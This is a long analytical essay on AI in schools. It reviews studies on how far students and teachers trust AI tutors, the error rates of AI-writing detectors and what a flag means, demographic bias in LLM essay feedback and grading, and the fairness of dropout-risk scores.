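One could reply that AI tutors are now much more accurate than those in some of these studies. GPT-4's quiz errors date from 2023, and researchers planted many of the others. In a UK trial in May and June 2025, human tutors reviewed messages from LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, before students aged 13 to 15 saw them, and approved 76.4% with little or no editing, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the paper on the trial, found that students corrected their mistakes about as often with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor. The rate was 91.2% with human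 tutors and 65.4% with pre-written hints.

This is good evidence that an AI tutor can teach well under supervision. It is weaker evidence on whether students rely on AI only when it is right, because the supervisors were there to catch errors before students had to.

A more accurate tutor helps even students who never check its answers. In the earlier example, the selective student accepted five wrong answers from a tutor that was right 80% of the time. If the tutor were right 99% of the time, a student who accepted everything would accept only one wrong answer. Improving the tutor's accuracy would probably help most students more than checking its answers more carefully.

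The remaining errors could be harder to notice, though. Someone who checked every answer from the better tutor would find one mistake per hundred checks, and might reasonably stop checking. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* accepts that accuracy has improved greatly, especially in maths, but argues that the polished tone of AI feedback will keep hiding errors as they become rarer. This is plausible but largely untested. The AI help was flawed 43% of the time in the programming study and 50% in the writing study, and the maths feedback experiment jumped from no errors to half. Students who meet that many mistakes may become suspicious, so these experiments could overstate how many of a good modern tutor's errors students would catch.

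Accuracy is also harder to pin down outside maths. In language learning, Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) count identifying the cause of an error and deciding which problems to tackle first among the things that good feedback must get right. They warn that AI feedback can fail in ways that even teachers find difficult to detect. (Correct answers can still cost students skill if they replace practice, which is a separate problem.)

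### What changes teachers' trust

Research on teachers mostly measures attitudes. In a review of this research, Zammit and colleagues describe a 2022 questionnaire that measures the benefits teachers expect separately from their worries about transparency, lost human judgement and AI's lack of emotional understanding. Teachers often saw uses for AI in teaching but distrusted its opacity.

Teachers who know more about AI specifically, rather than having more general digital skill, tend to trust it more. Trust is also related to beliefs about teaching. Teachers who think students learn by building their own understanding are more likely to see AI as compatible with their work than those who see teaching as passing on knowledge. Age, gender and years of experience are weak predictors, although some very experienced teachers may be more doubtful about AI that diagnoses or evaluates students.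 These are all associations, and teachers who already like AI may simply learn more about it, so the findings do not establish that a training course would change anyone's trust.

The review also reports algorithm aversion, in which teachers trust human expertise over AI even when the AI's output is demonstrably accurate. This is closer to a finding about calibration than the other findings are, because it takes accuracy into account. Zammit and colleagues suggest that teachers may worry more about losing their professional judgement than about the technology failing. But low trust is sometimes justified, and a trainer who persuaded a teacher to use an unreliable grading tool would make things worse.

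As with the graduate students, teachers' use of AI does not always match their trust in it. Anxiety about AI does not reliably predict that a teacher will resist it, and teachers may use a tool despite unresolved concerns if their school seems to expect it. A useful next study would give teachers AI feedback with known errors and record what they change. The LearnLM trial came close to this with its supervising tutors, but their approval rate measures how often they agreed with the AI. By itself, it doesn't show how many approved messages were wrong or how many edits were unnecessary.

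### What happens to trust after a failure

A student who notices a chatbot's mistake might check its answers more carefully from then on, stop using it, or forget the mistake by the next assignment. There is very little evidence on which response is most common. The programming study measured trust before and after a single session. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* cites a survey that questioned people in the United States, Spain and Chile twice, but the survey was about AI-generated news and did not track how anyone responded to a particular error.

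The quiz study comes closest, because Zheng and colleagues put each student's conversations in order. The sessions ran over three weeks, but each student answered only about three questions, possibly within half an hour. Of the 182 students, 87 used ChatGPT once and then stopped. They got the question wrong 67% of the time, compared with 54% in the conversations of students who came back, which might suggest that a bad first experience discouraged them. But ChatGPT was wrong in at most 20 of these 87 cases. Most of the students who stopped had received correct information and either misapplied it, ignored it or not needed it, so the study is better evidence about giving up after a disappointing result than about losing trust after an AI error.

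## How does AI change trust between students and teachers?

AI can change how much students and teachers trust each other, even when one of them isn't using it. If Dana's teacher believes most of the class had a chatbot write the essay, Dana comes under suspicion too, even though she wrote every word herself.

*An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* (Tench, Weinstein and colleagues, 2026) describes "two-way suspicion", in which students and teachers each suspect the other of using AI, and trust suffers whether or not anybody did. The report, from the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, draws on interviews with 12 educators and 31 people aged 15 to 19, and on a nationally representative survey of over 1,000 American public school teachers and principals.

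Among those surveyed who had faced a dilemma involving AI, 74% of teachers and 69% of principals described one related to cheating. Tench and colleagues use "AI-dar" for a teacher's hunch that a student has used AI, which the teacher can't prove and the student can't disprove. Some students therefore deliberately did worse work to avoid being flagged.

It is reasonable for Dana to write clumsily on purpose when her work may be read by teachers like the one who wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that great work now brings scepticism instead of pride. Polished writing could get her accused of using AI. But writing clumsily gives her less practice at writing well, and her teacher gets a worse idea of what she can do.

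The study's design limits what these findings can show. The 74% figure excludes teachers who had no AI dilemma to describe, so it is not the share of all teachers who have dealt with AI cheating. Thirty-one interviews can show that some students hold back, but not how many. According to ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026), the survey ran in April and May 2025 and some of the student interviews took place from April to June 2026, so the two groups were partly describing different school years. The study also has no measure of trust from before chatbots for comparison, and it did not check how often the teachers' hunches were right.

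### What larger surveys add

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a summer 2025 survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology of 1,030 American students in grades 9 to 12, along with 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12. Half of the students agreed that using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher. Agreement was 46% among students who reported few or no uses of AI in their classes and 56% among those who reported many.

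The gap between those groups is fairly small. Nearly half of the students who see little AI in class still agree, so some of them may be expressing a general view of AI rather than something they have experienced. The gap was bigger on another question. Overall, 38% of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something, from 25% in the group with the fewest uses of AI to 52% in the group with the most. AI might be drawing students away from teachers, or schools that use a lot of AI might have students who already liked it.

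Teachers are more inclined to blame AI. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 American schoolteachers in April and May, 59% agreed that AI is eroding trust between students and teachers, while 23% disagreed and most of the rest didn't know. The margin of error was five percentage points. Almost half of the sample taught grades 1 to 5, where take-home essays are presumably rarer, so the figure could be higher among teachers who assign a lot of writing. Brookings' *When teachers lose trust in student work* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that AI had already made more than half of US teachers in grades 6 to 12 "more distrustful" of whether students' work was authentic.

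Some of this distrust is deserved. In Laird and colleagues' survey, 53% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for homework help when the teacher did not allow it. Education Week (2026) reports that six in ten students believe AI cheating happens regularly at their school. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI.

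A teacher who trusted every essay as much as in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would often be wrong about who wrote it. Falling trust does the most damage when teachers suspect students who didn't use AI, and how often that happens depends on how well teachers and their software can detect AI use.

### How good are the hunches?

Isley and colleagues also had five admissions officers each read up to 100 essays, half of them probably written by people and half by AI, and rate each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would correctly identify the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

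The detector also flagged about 68% of the essays that the officers leaned towards calling AI-written, so roughly a third of the essays they suspected were probably written by humans. Half of all the essays in this set were AI-written, but in a class where fewer students used AI, a larger share of the suspected essays would be human-written.

The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written. This held after the researchers adjusted for the applicant's background, an automated measure of the essay's quality and whether the detector classified it as AI-written. The adjustment may have missed real weaknesses that the officers noticed. But if the result is right, a student can lose marks because her essay sounds like AI, and she gets no chance to reply because no one accuses her. Dana's teacher has read her work all year, so might do better than the officers,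 who were judging strangers.

### How AI detectors work

An AI detector usually gives a score or a label such as "AI-generated", which seems more reliable than a hunch. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families.

The simplest detectors measure how predictable the words in a text are. A language model can estimate the probability of each word given the words before it, and AI-written text tends to use more probable words than human writing does. Researchers say that highly predictable text has low "perplexity". Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is roughly how much the predictability, or the length and structure of the sentences, varies through the text.

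"Zero-shot" detectors use language-model probabilities in more elaborate ways, for instance by comparing the probabilities that two models give to the same text, and are not trained on labelled examples. Classifiers are trained on large collections of human and AI writing and learn whatever patterns separate the two, which may include features of style unrelated to who wrote the text.

With any of these methods, someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but lets more AI writing through. A school that buys a detector also adopts the vendor's judgment about which mistake is worse.

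### The 2023 finding about non-native writers

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opens with what appears to be the same study, a test of seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly classed more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

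Predictability seems to explain most of this. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, so their next word is easier to guess. False flags fell sharply when ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and rose when it simplified the vocabulary in the American children's essays. A student writing in a second language could therefore reduce her risk of a false accusation by using AI.

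Later tests suggest that the result depends heavily on the detector. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, when AI was very unlikely to have written them. One detector flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. Four detectors that rely on simple word statistics had false-positive rates above 99%, while four of the six zero-shot detectors stayed below 1%.

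The company's human editors then improved the English, which raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. The study included no native writers, so it can't measure a gap between them and non-native writers. It does show that it is too broad to claim either that AI detectors are biased against non-native writers or that they no longer are.

The evidence on current commercial products is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found that one of them, GPTZero, flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part. They also found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, responded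 to the 2023 study by reporting that its false positives differed significantly only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

I would not infer from these results that second-language pupils are now safe. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write much better English than a fourteen-year-old who moved to the country last year, and a teacher may use whichever free detector comes up first. Still, the 2023 figures are a poor guide to the best detectors.

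Chambers and Kelley studied autistic people, another group that often reports false accusations. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 AI detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector is old and the researchers could only guess who was autistic.

### Error rates in 2026

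Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), including 10% of the fiction. All three caught almost everything that current AI models wrote from a basic prompt. But when Epoch AI showed the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these pieces, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

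*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 26% to 45% of abstracts that an AI had rewritten, depending on the field. The best detectors now rarely flag human writing but still miss a lot of AI writing.

These tests used reasonably long passages of professional prose, and much schoolwork is neither long nor professional. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the same three companies' detectors, and all of them lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A homework answer could easily be that short.

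Essays that a student wrote and an AI then polished are a harder problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested AI detectors on 642 published abstracts and on LLM rewrites of them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written. When the LLM was given only the abstract and told to improve its prose, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on when the abstracts were published.

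Karr and colleagues then ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors caught at most 4% of them. On these figures, a student who writes her own essay and asks a chatbot to tidy the English is more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write everything and then disguises it. The instructions did allow more than grammar correction, and whether such help counts as cheating depends on the school's rules. A detector's score doesn't settle that, because it is based on the essay's wording, not on whose ideas it contains.

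### What a flag means

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, 200 of which are AI-written. Its detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the other 800. It therefore flags 160 essays correctly and 16 wrongly, so about 9% of the flagged students are innocent.

If only 50 of the essays are AI-written, the same detector makes 40 correct flags and 19 false ones, so 32% of the flagged students are innocent. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are fewer guilty students and more innocent ones to flag by mistake. A teacher who hears "2% false positives" may conclude that a flagged student is 98% likely to be guilty, which is wrong in both cases.

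Nobody knows what share of the essays for a particular assignment are written by AI. *College students, professors are making their own AI rules* (Gaines, 2026) cites a poll in which about 19% of American undergraduates said they had used AI to write full essays. That resembles the first case, but the poll counts students, some of whom may have done this only once, so the share of essays could be much lower. Students may also under-report it.

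The false-positive rate matters at least as much. Turnitin has reported a rate of 0.51% for whole documents, according to *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, a page by its competitor Pangram. The table repeats the calculation with that rate and two from the independent tests, assuming in each case that the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays.

| False-positive rate | Flagged students who are innocent, if 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written | If 50 of 1,000 are AI-written |
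|---|---|---|
| 4% (Originality.ai in Epoch AI's test) | 17% | 49% |
| 2% (the example above) | 9% | 32% |
| 0.5% (Turnitin's own figure, rounded) | 2% | 11% |
| 0.02% (Pangram on scientific abstracts) | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If the lowest rate held for ordinary schoolwork, a flag would be strong evidence that AI had produced or rewritten the text, but at the highest rate a flag could be wrong almost as often as it is right. A teacher who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell how strong the evidence is.

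If an AI detector has a false-positive rate of 2%, a student who writes 20 honest essays in a year has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, assuming errors are random. But they probably aren't random, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing is likely to be flagged repeatedly. A teacher could easily mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

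### False accusations

In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. Some of all those who reported a false accusation may have used AI, and the figure doesn't separate accusations based on software from those based on a hunch. If teachers suspect some students more readily than others, a better detector would solve only part of the problem.

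Some institutions decided early that the risk of false positives was too high. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, saying the tool would have wrongly flagged hundreds of student papers in a year, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work*.

An accusation of cheating with AI can change how a student works even if the teacher later drops it. *Another AI Side Effect* (Toppo, 2025) describes research by Tim Gorichanaz of Drexel University, who analysed students' Reddit threads from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Many students said their instructors trusted them and would give them the benefit of the doubt. Others were surprised by an accusation and planned to work "defensively" from then on, for example by recording their screens. One complained that an instructor trusted detectors "more than she trusts us". People with a grievance are more likely to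 post, so the threads can't show how common these experiences were.

Most teachers don't seem to treat a detector's result as final. In the Ipsos poll, 42% of teachers had never used a detector. Of the 291 who had, 13% relied on it a lot to decide whether work was a student's own, 38% relied on it a little and 48% not at all. Yet 64% of all teachers polled wanted their school or district to provide detection software for free.

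Schools have given teachers and students little guidance on AI use. Laird and colleagues found that only 15% of teachers had received training that covered how to respond when they suspect forbidden AI use, and 22% of students had received information from their school about when they may use AI on assignments. Without clear rules, a teacher and a student can agree on what the student did but disagree about whether it was cheating.

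### When the teacher uses AI

Students also have reason to be suspicious of teachers. Toppo quotes a Californian high school student whose teacher presented slides that the class immediately assumed ChatGPT had made. "There was a palpable feeling of distrust in the room," the student said. In Laird and colleagues' survey, half of students and half of parents agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job.

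That question covers all uses of AI together, and people may object to some much more than others. For example, AI-written comments on an essay may bother students more than an AI-written quiz, because the teacher may not have read the essay. A student who thinks nobody read her work has less reason to take the comments seriously or to try hard next time. Such feedback still seems uncommon in American schools. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of teachers had used AI for work, and 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, which is about 9% of all teachers. More than half of the AI users had planned lessons with it.

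Many complaints concern secrecy as well as AI itself. Toppo reports that Jiahui Luo of the Education University of Hong Kong found in 2024 that many college students resented the lack of what Luo called "two-way transparency". They had to declare their own AI use, and a few had to hand over chat records, but their teachers often disclosed nothing. Laird and colleagues mention an American student who filed a complaint about a professor's use of AI and asked for a tuition refund.

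Rules on disclosure cover students more often than teachers. In the Ipsos poll, 33% of teachers said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 23% said it had one on teachers' use. Some teachers may not know what they should disclose, since 24% told Laird and colleagues that AI had automatically appeared in an education tool they already used.

Teachers who tell students they use AI for feedback could lose some trust, if students who would never have noticed now think less of the feedback. The admissions experiment offers some support for this, because readers gave lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-written. But it tested suspicion of applicants, not honest disclosure by a teacher, which students might reward. To separate dislike of AI from dislike of secrecy, an experiment would have to give students identical comments and vary both what they learn about the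 AI and whether they hear it from the teacher or find out for themselves.

Students also have to choose whether to disclose their AI use, and disclosure is riskier for them. If a teacher marks down work with declared AI help, a student who admits to using a chatbot for an outline loses marks, while a classmate who did the same and keeps quiet probably doesn't. Lydia Bach, a twelfth-grader, told ABC News that students learn to feel ashamed of using AI and so hide it. She also said she trusted teachers more if they were willing to discuss it openly.

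### Did the distrust start with AI?

Bach thinks that students and teachers have always clashed over trust and that AI has let the problem grow. Gorichanaz similarly told Toppo that AI is "just another step" in the old problem of cheating. Long before chatbots, researchers had found that students cheat when they see no point in an assignment, are short of time, feel intimidated by the stakes or don't think they can succeed.

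The Ipsos poll partly supports this reply. In it, 49% of teachers said that trust between teachers and students had got worse over the past ten years, 12% said it had improved and 39% saw no change. More than six of those years came before ChatGPT's release, and the decade also included the pandemic. Liz Shulman, an English teacher near Chicago, told Toppo that school had become "much more transactional" since the lockdowns, and that students who miss a lesson check Google Classroom instead of asking her what they missed.

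In the poll results, 59% of teachers think AI is eroding trust but only 49% think trust has declined, so at least one teacher in ten thinks AI is eroding trust but does not think trust has declined overall. Some of these teachers may think other changes have made up for AI's effect. Others may just have agreed with a statement that sounded right, which is a reason not to treat the 59% as a measurement of that effect.

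Still, AI can make an old problem worse because it has changed what teachers and students can prove. When a student copied from a website, plagiarism software could show the teacher the original, and the student could look at the same two passages and explain them. AI detectors can't produce that kind of evidence, as Chambers and Kelley point out. There is no original to find, so Dana's teacher can show her only a score, and Dana has nothing to compare with her essay to show that the score is wrong.

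## Are some groups of students served worse than others?

When Dana's teacher asks an LLM to comment on her essay, the teacher might add a line about Dana, such as "This student is an English language learner" or "This student is unmotivated". Good feedback depends partly on who will read it, but the comments may then reflect what the model associates with such students more than what Dana wrote.

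To test whether a model treats groups of students differently, researchers give it the same essay several times and change only the description of the student. If the comments change consistently, the description must be the cause. Just comparing the comments that different groups receive wouldn't show this, because the groups also write different essays. Audits like this are inexpensive and give good evidence of how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence of how its comments affect the students who read them.

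### The same essay from a different student

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, ran an audit of this kind with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) were instructed to comment on each essay as an English teacher. Some instructions didn't describe the student. Others included one extra sentence that did, for example by stating that the student was Black, was female, had a learning disability or did not meet academic standards.

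The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common under one description of the student. Suppose "great" accounts for 200 of every 10,000 words written to students labelled Black, and 100 of every 10,000 written to students labelled white. The odds of picking it at random are 200 to 9,800 in the first set and 100 to 9,900 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2. Tan and colleagues took the logarithm of this ratio, so that zero means no difference. They pulled the figures for rare words towards zero, because a word that appears three times in one set and once in the other may differ only by chance. They then divided each log-odds ratio by its standard error, kept the words with a statistically significant difference, and focused on those that stood out in more than one model.

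The models gave different feedback on identical essays depending on how the student was labelled. Feedback to students labelled Black used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. One comment invited the writer to consider how community service could empower "young Black leaders". Students labelled Hispanic saw "English", "vocabulary" and "family" more often, and girls saw more of "love" and "wonderful". For English language learners, the models concentrated on verbs, plurals and apostrophes and said less about argument and reasoning. They told White students more often to back up a claim.

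Tan and colleagues describe two related biases, too much praise and too little criticism. A student who hears only that her story is powerful doesn't find out that her second argument has no evidence. She also has no way of knowing that a classmate with the same essay would have been told about the problem.

Some of these differences were fairly large in relative terms. The 20 most distinctive words in feedback to Black students made up about 1% of the words counted when the model was given no information about the student, and about 2.9% when it was told the student was Black. The corresponding share for English language learners rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers chose these words for being more common in that feedback. Labelling the student white also slightly increased the use of words associated with Black students, which suggests that any mention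 of race makes the models write more about identity.

Some of these differences are fair. A teacher who mentions a learning disability may want shorter sentences in the comments, and an English language learner may well benefit from more help with grammar. But the help with grammar seems to have displaced comments on reasoning, which the learner needs as much as other students do. It is harder to justify any change in the advice based on race.

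Teachers presumably don't often tell a chatbot a student's race, but they might easily paste in a name. Tan and colleagues repeated the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Names associated with Black students brought more of the words on the list for Black students, but the effects of names were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. The study is strong evidence that these models respond to labels, but much weaker evidence that they treat students differently when no label is given.

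### Losing marks for style

A grading model could still disadvantage some groups without any label, if it responds to how they write. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 essay, 20 maths and 20 programming questions. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of a non-native speaker. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, marked every version out of 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal language.

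The models took marks off the essays anyway. On average, Llama scored the informal versions 1.90 points lower than the originals, and Qwen scored them 1.20 lower. Non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 points with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen, and grammar mistakes lowered them by 0.60 and 0.30. In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant penalty, which was 0.40 points from Qwen for non-native phrasing in maths. This makes sense because "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" still leads to the right value of x, whereas an essay has no single answer for the model to check.

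This test was small, and each average comes from 20 essays that the researchers both wrote and altered. They meant to keep the content the same, but an argument in slang may also be less precise, and the human scores applied to each question, not to each version of the answer. We therefore don't know how many points a teacher with the same instructions would have taken off. The study also varied style, not the writer's identity, so it matters for group fairness only to the extent that groups write differently, which they often do. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated marking, cites research in which African American English triggered bias in LLMs.

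*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that Gayed had trained to mark essays on a five-point scale. The model scored 12,100 real essays from the TOEFL English test, written by people with 11 different first languages. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Among essays in the same band, those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

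An audit of overall accuracy would have missed that the model's mistakes hurt Japanese speakers more than German speakers. The model agreed with the human band for 79% of the Japanese speakers' essays and 77% of the German speakers', but it lowered 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays to medium, compared with 14% of the German speakers'.

Gayed doesn't conclude that the model is definitely biased, and that caution seems right because each band covers a range of scores. Of the German speakers' essays, 61% were in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. If the German speakers' high-band essays were also nearer the top of the band, some of the extra points the model gave them would be deserved. The public data contain only the bands, so nobody can check this without the original scores. Gayed did rule out the explanation that the model was trained on too few essays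 from some groups. The training data included about as many essays by Korean speakers (56) as by Spanish speakers (52), yet the model scored the Korean speakers lower than average for their band and the Spanish speakers higher.

A shortage of training examples does seem to matter in other systems. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines automated marking of answers from a Californian science test. High-scoring English language learners were scarce in the training data, so the model learned to associate good answers with the way native speakers write, and gave these learners lower scores than they deserved. The researchers added artificial strong answers by English language learners to the training data. This reduced the bias about as much as adding more real answers did, without making the marking less accurate overall. The result is encouraging, but a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot can't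 use this fix, because it requires training the model.

### Simpler explanations for poorer students

Students who ask a chatbot for help often tell it something about themselves. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) invented 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles that varied in characteristics such as income, disability and type of college. They had four LLMs, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, explain maths and science problems to these invented students. They then estimated the school grade needed to read each explanation, using readability formulas based on features such as word and sentence length.

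All four models wrote at different grade levels depending on the student's income. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.2 for American students with high incomes and grade 10.6 for those with low incomes. It also wrote at grade 11.3 for American students without a disability and 10.6 for those with one, although another model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote at a higher level for Indian students with a disability than for those without. Race and caste mostly had no significant effect by themselves. The gap was widest when several disadvantages were combined, reaching 2.55 grade levels between the most and least privileged profiles.

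One of the researchers' own examples suggests that readability is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. The problem was about a lamp and a capacitor connected to a 200-volt alternating supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. Qwen 2.5 wrote at a grade 18.7 reading level for a rich student at one of India's elite institutes of technology and at grade 8.4 for a poor, rural, disabled student at a state college. In both explanations, it wrongly subtracted 100 from 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The correct figure is about 173, because the two voltages in such a circuit don't peak together.

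The poorer student did lose something, however, because both explanations had the same length limit, and the simpler one used its space on basic definitions while the other went on to solve the problem. The definitions might have helped a struggling student, but nothing in the profile indicated that this student was struggling. The model inferred that from the student's background, when it could have checked with a question or a sample of the student's work.

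### Boys, girls and feedback

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared the feedback that six models, some newer than those in the audits above, gave on 600 student essays. They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far the embedding moved when they changed the student's gender.

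In one test, the instructions said the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Three of the six models gave measurably different feedback to John and Emily. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini, medium for GPT-4o mini and large for Llama-3-8B. The researchers found no effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. In another test, they left out the writer's gender and changed gendered words in the essay, so that "cowboys" became "cowgirls". All six models' feedback changed when male words became female, but barely changed when female words became male. It's unclear why the effect went only one way.

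These distances show that the feedback changed, but not that it got worse for girls. Du and colleagues also read a sample of the feedback and concluded that the models gave boys more freedom to decide how to revise and gave girls more orders. The examples they quote fit this, but their counts are much less striking. On their measure of language that supports a student's autonomy, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. If this measures quality, Alex, whose gender the model wasn't given, got the worst feedback of the three.

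### Are newer models fairer?

Most of these audits used models that were already old by late 2026. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent ones, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek v3.2, though these now have successors too. It studied school counselling rather than feedback on essays. Each model played an experienced counsellor, read a short description of a student and picked one of four answers to a question, such as how ambitious the student's plans after school should be. The researchers collected 243,000 answers and compared those for "a student" with those for "a low-income student", "an Asian female student" and so on.

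Income had the largest effect. Given only the label, the model rated low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student on a four-point scale of prospects after graduation, and affluent students 0.39 points above. Race had less consistent effects, which often favoured the student. For instance, the model gave Asian students and Black girls more ambitious college recommendations than the unlabelled student.

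The models differed a lot. GPT-5.2 showed no significant difference for 13 of the 14 groups, while Grok had the widest gap between rich and poor. These models came out at around the same time, so a school can't assume that a recent model is fair.

Giving the model concrete facts about the student, such as marks and attendance, also reduced bias. A label moved the answer by 0.07 points on average with these facts, compared with 0.19 with vague descriptions. Models seem to rely on stereotypes when they have little information about a student. However, one of the DeepSeek models remained biased even when it was given average marks and attendance.

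I expect this to carry over to essay feedback only in part. The models in Tan and colleagues' audit were given the whole essay, which is very concrete information, and the labels still changed what they wrote. GPT-5.2 might do better than those older models. But choosing a letter from A to D is very different from writing comments, and a model could choose the same letter for every group and still praise some students more than others. The next step is to repeat the essay audit with current models, which would be inexpensive because the essays are public.

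### Predicting who will drop out

Early-warning systems like the one that gave Dana a risk score have been controversial for some time. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup investigated Wisconsin's dropout algorithm and called it "racially inequitable". The algorithm raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic students more often than about white students. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites that investigation. In 2024 Denisa Gándara and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that predict success at college. The American Educational Research Association warned that universities' algorithms "may be racially biased" in a release cited in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026).

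The harm depends on what the school does with a flag. If the school offers flagged students free tutoring, a false alarm does little harm, and the students who lose out are the ones the system misses. But *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can change how teachers and advisers treat a student and reduce the support they offer, which could help cause the predicted failure.

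*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented but realistic example of each mistake. The system flags one student, the first in her family to go to college, largely because of her postcode, funding and family background. She is managing well, but she takes the flag as a sign that she doesn't belong. The other is an international student who is struggling in his third language. International students at his college have usually finished their courses, so the system predicts that he will too, and no adviser contacts him.

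Leaving race out of the model may not help much, because postcode, first language and funding can reveal it indirectly. It may not make predictions much less accurate either. McConvey and colleagues cite work by Juan Perdomo and colleagues in Wisconsin, where models that used information about communities, without explicitly using race or gender, predicted as well as models based on individuals.

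### Why a risk score can't be fair in every way

When groups of students have different dropout rates, a model that predicts dropout usually can't equalise the rates of every kind of mistake across those groups, even though that seems a reasonable requirement.

Suppose a college has two groups of 1,000 students each. In group A, 30% will drop out, and in group B, 10% will. In both groups, the model finds 60% of the students who will drop out, and 60% of its flags are right.

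| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will drop out | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| All flagged students | 300 | 100 |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Students who will stay | 700 | 900 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 120 (17.1%) | 40 (4.4%) |

The college could truthfully say that the model finds the same share of dropouts in both groups and that flagged students are equally likely to drop out in either group. But among students who will finish their course, those in group A are almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

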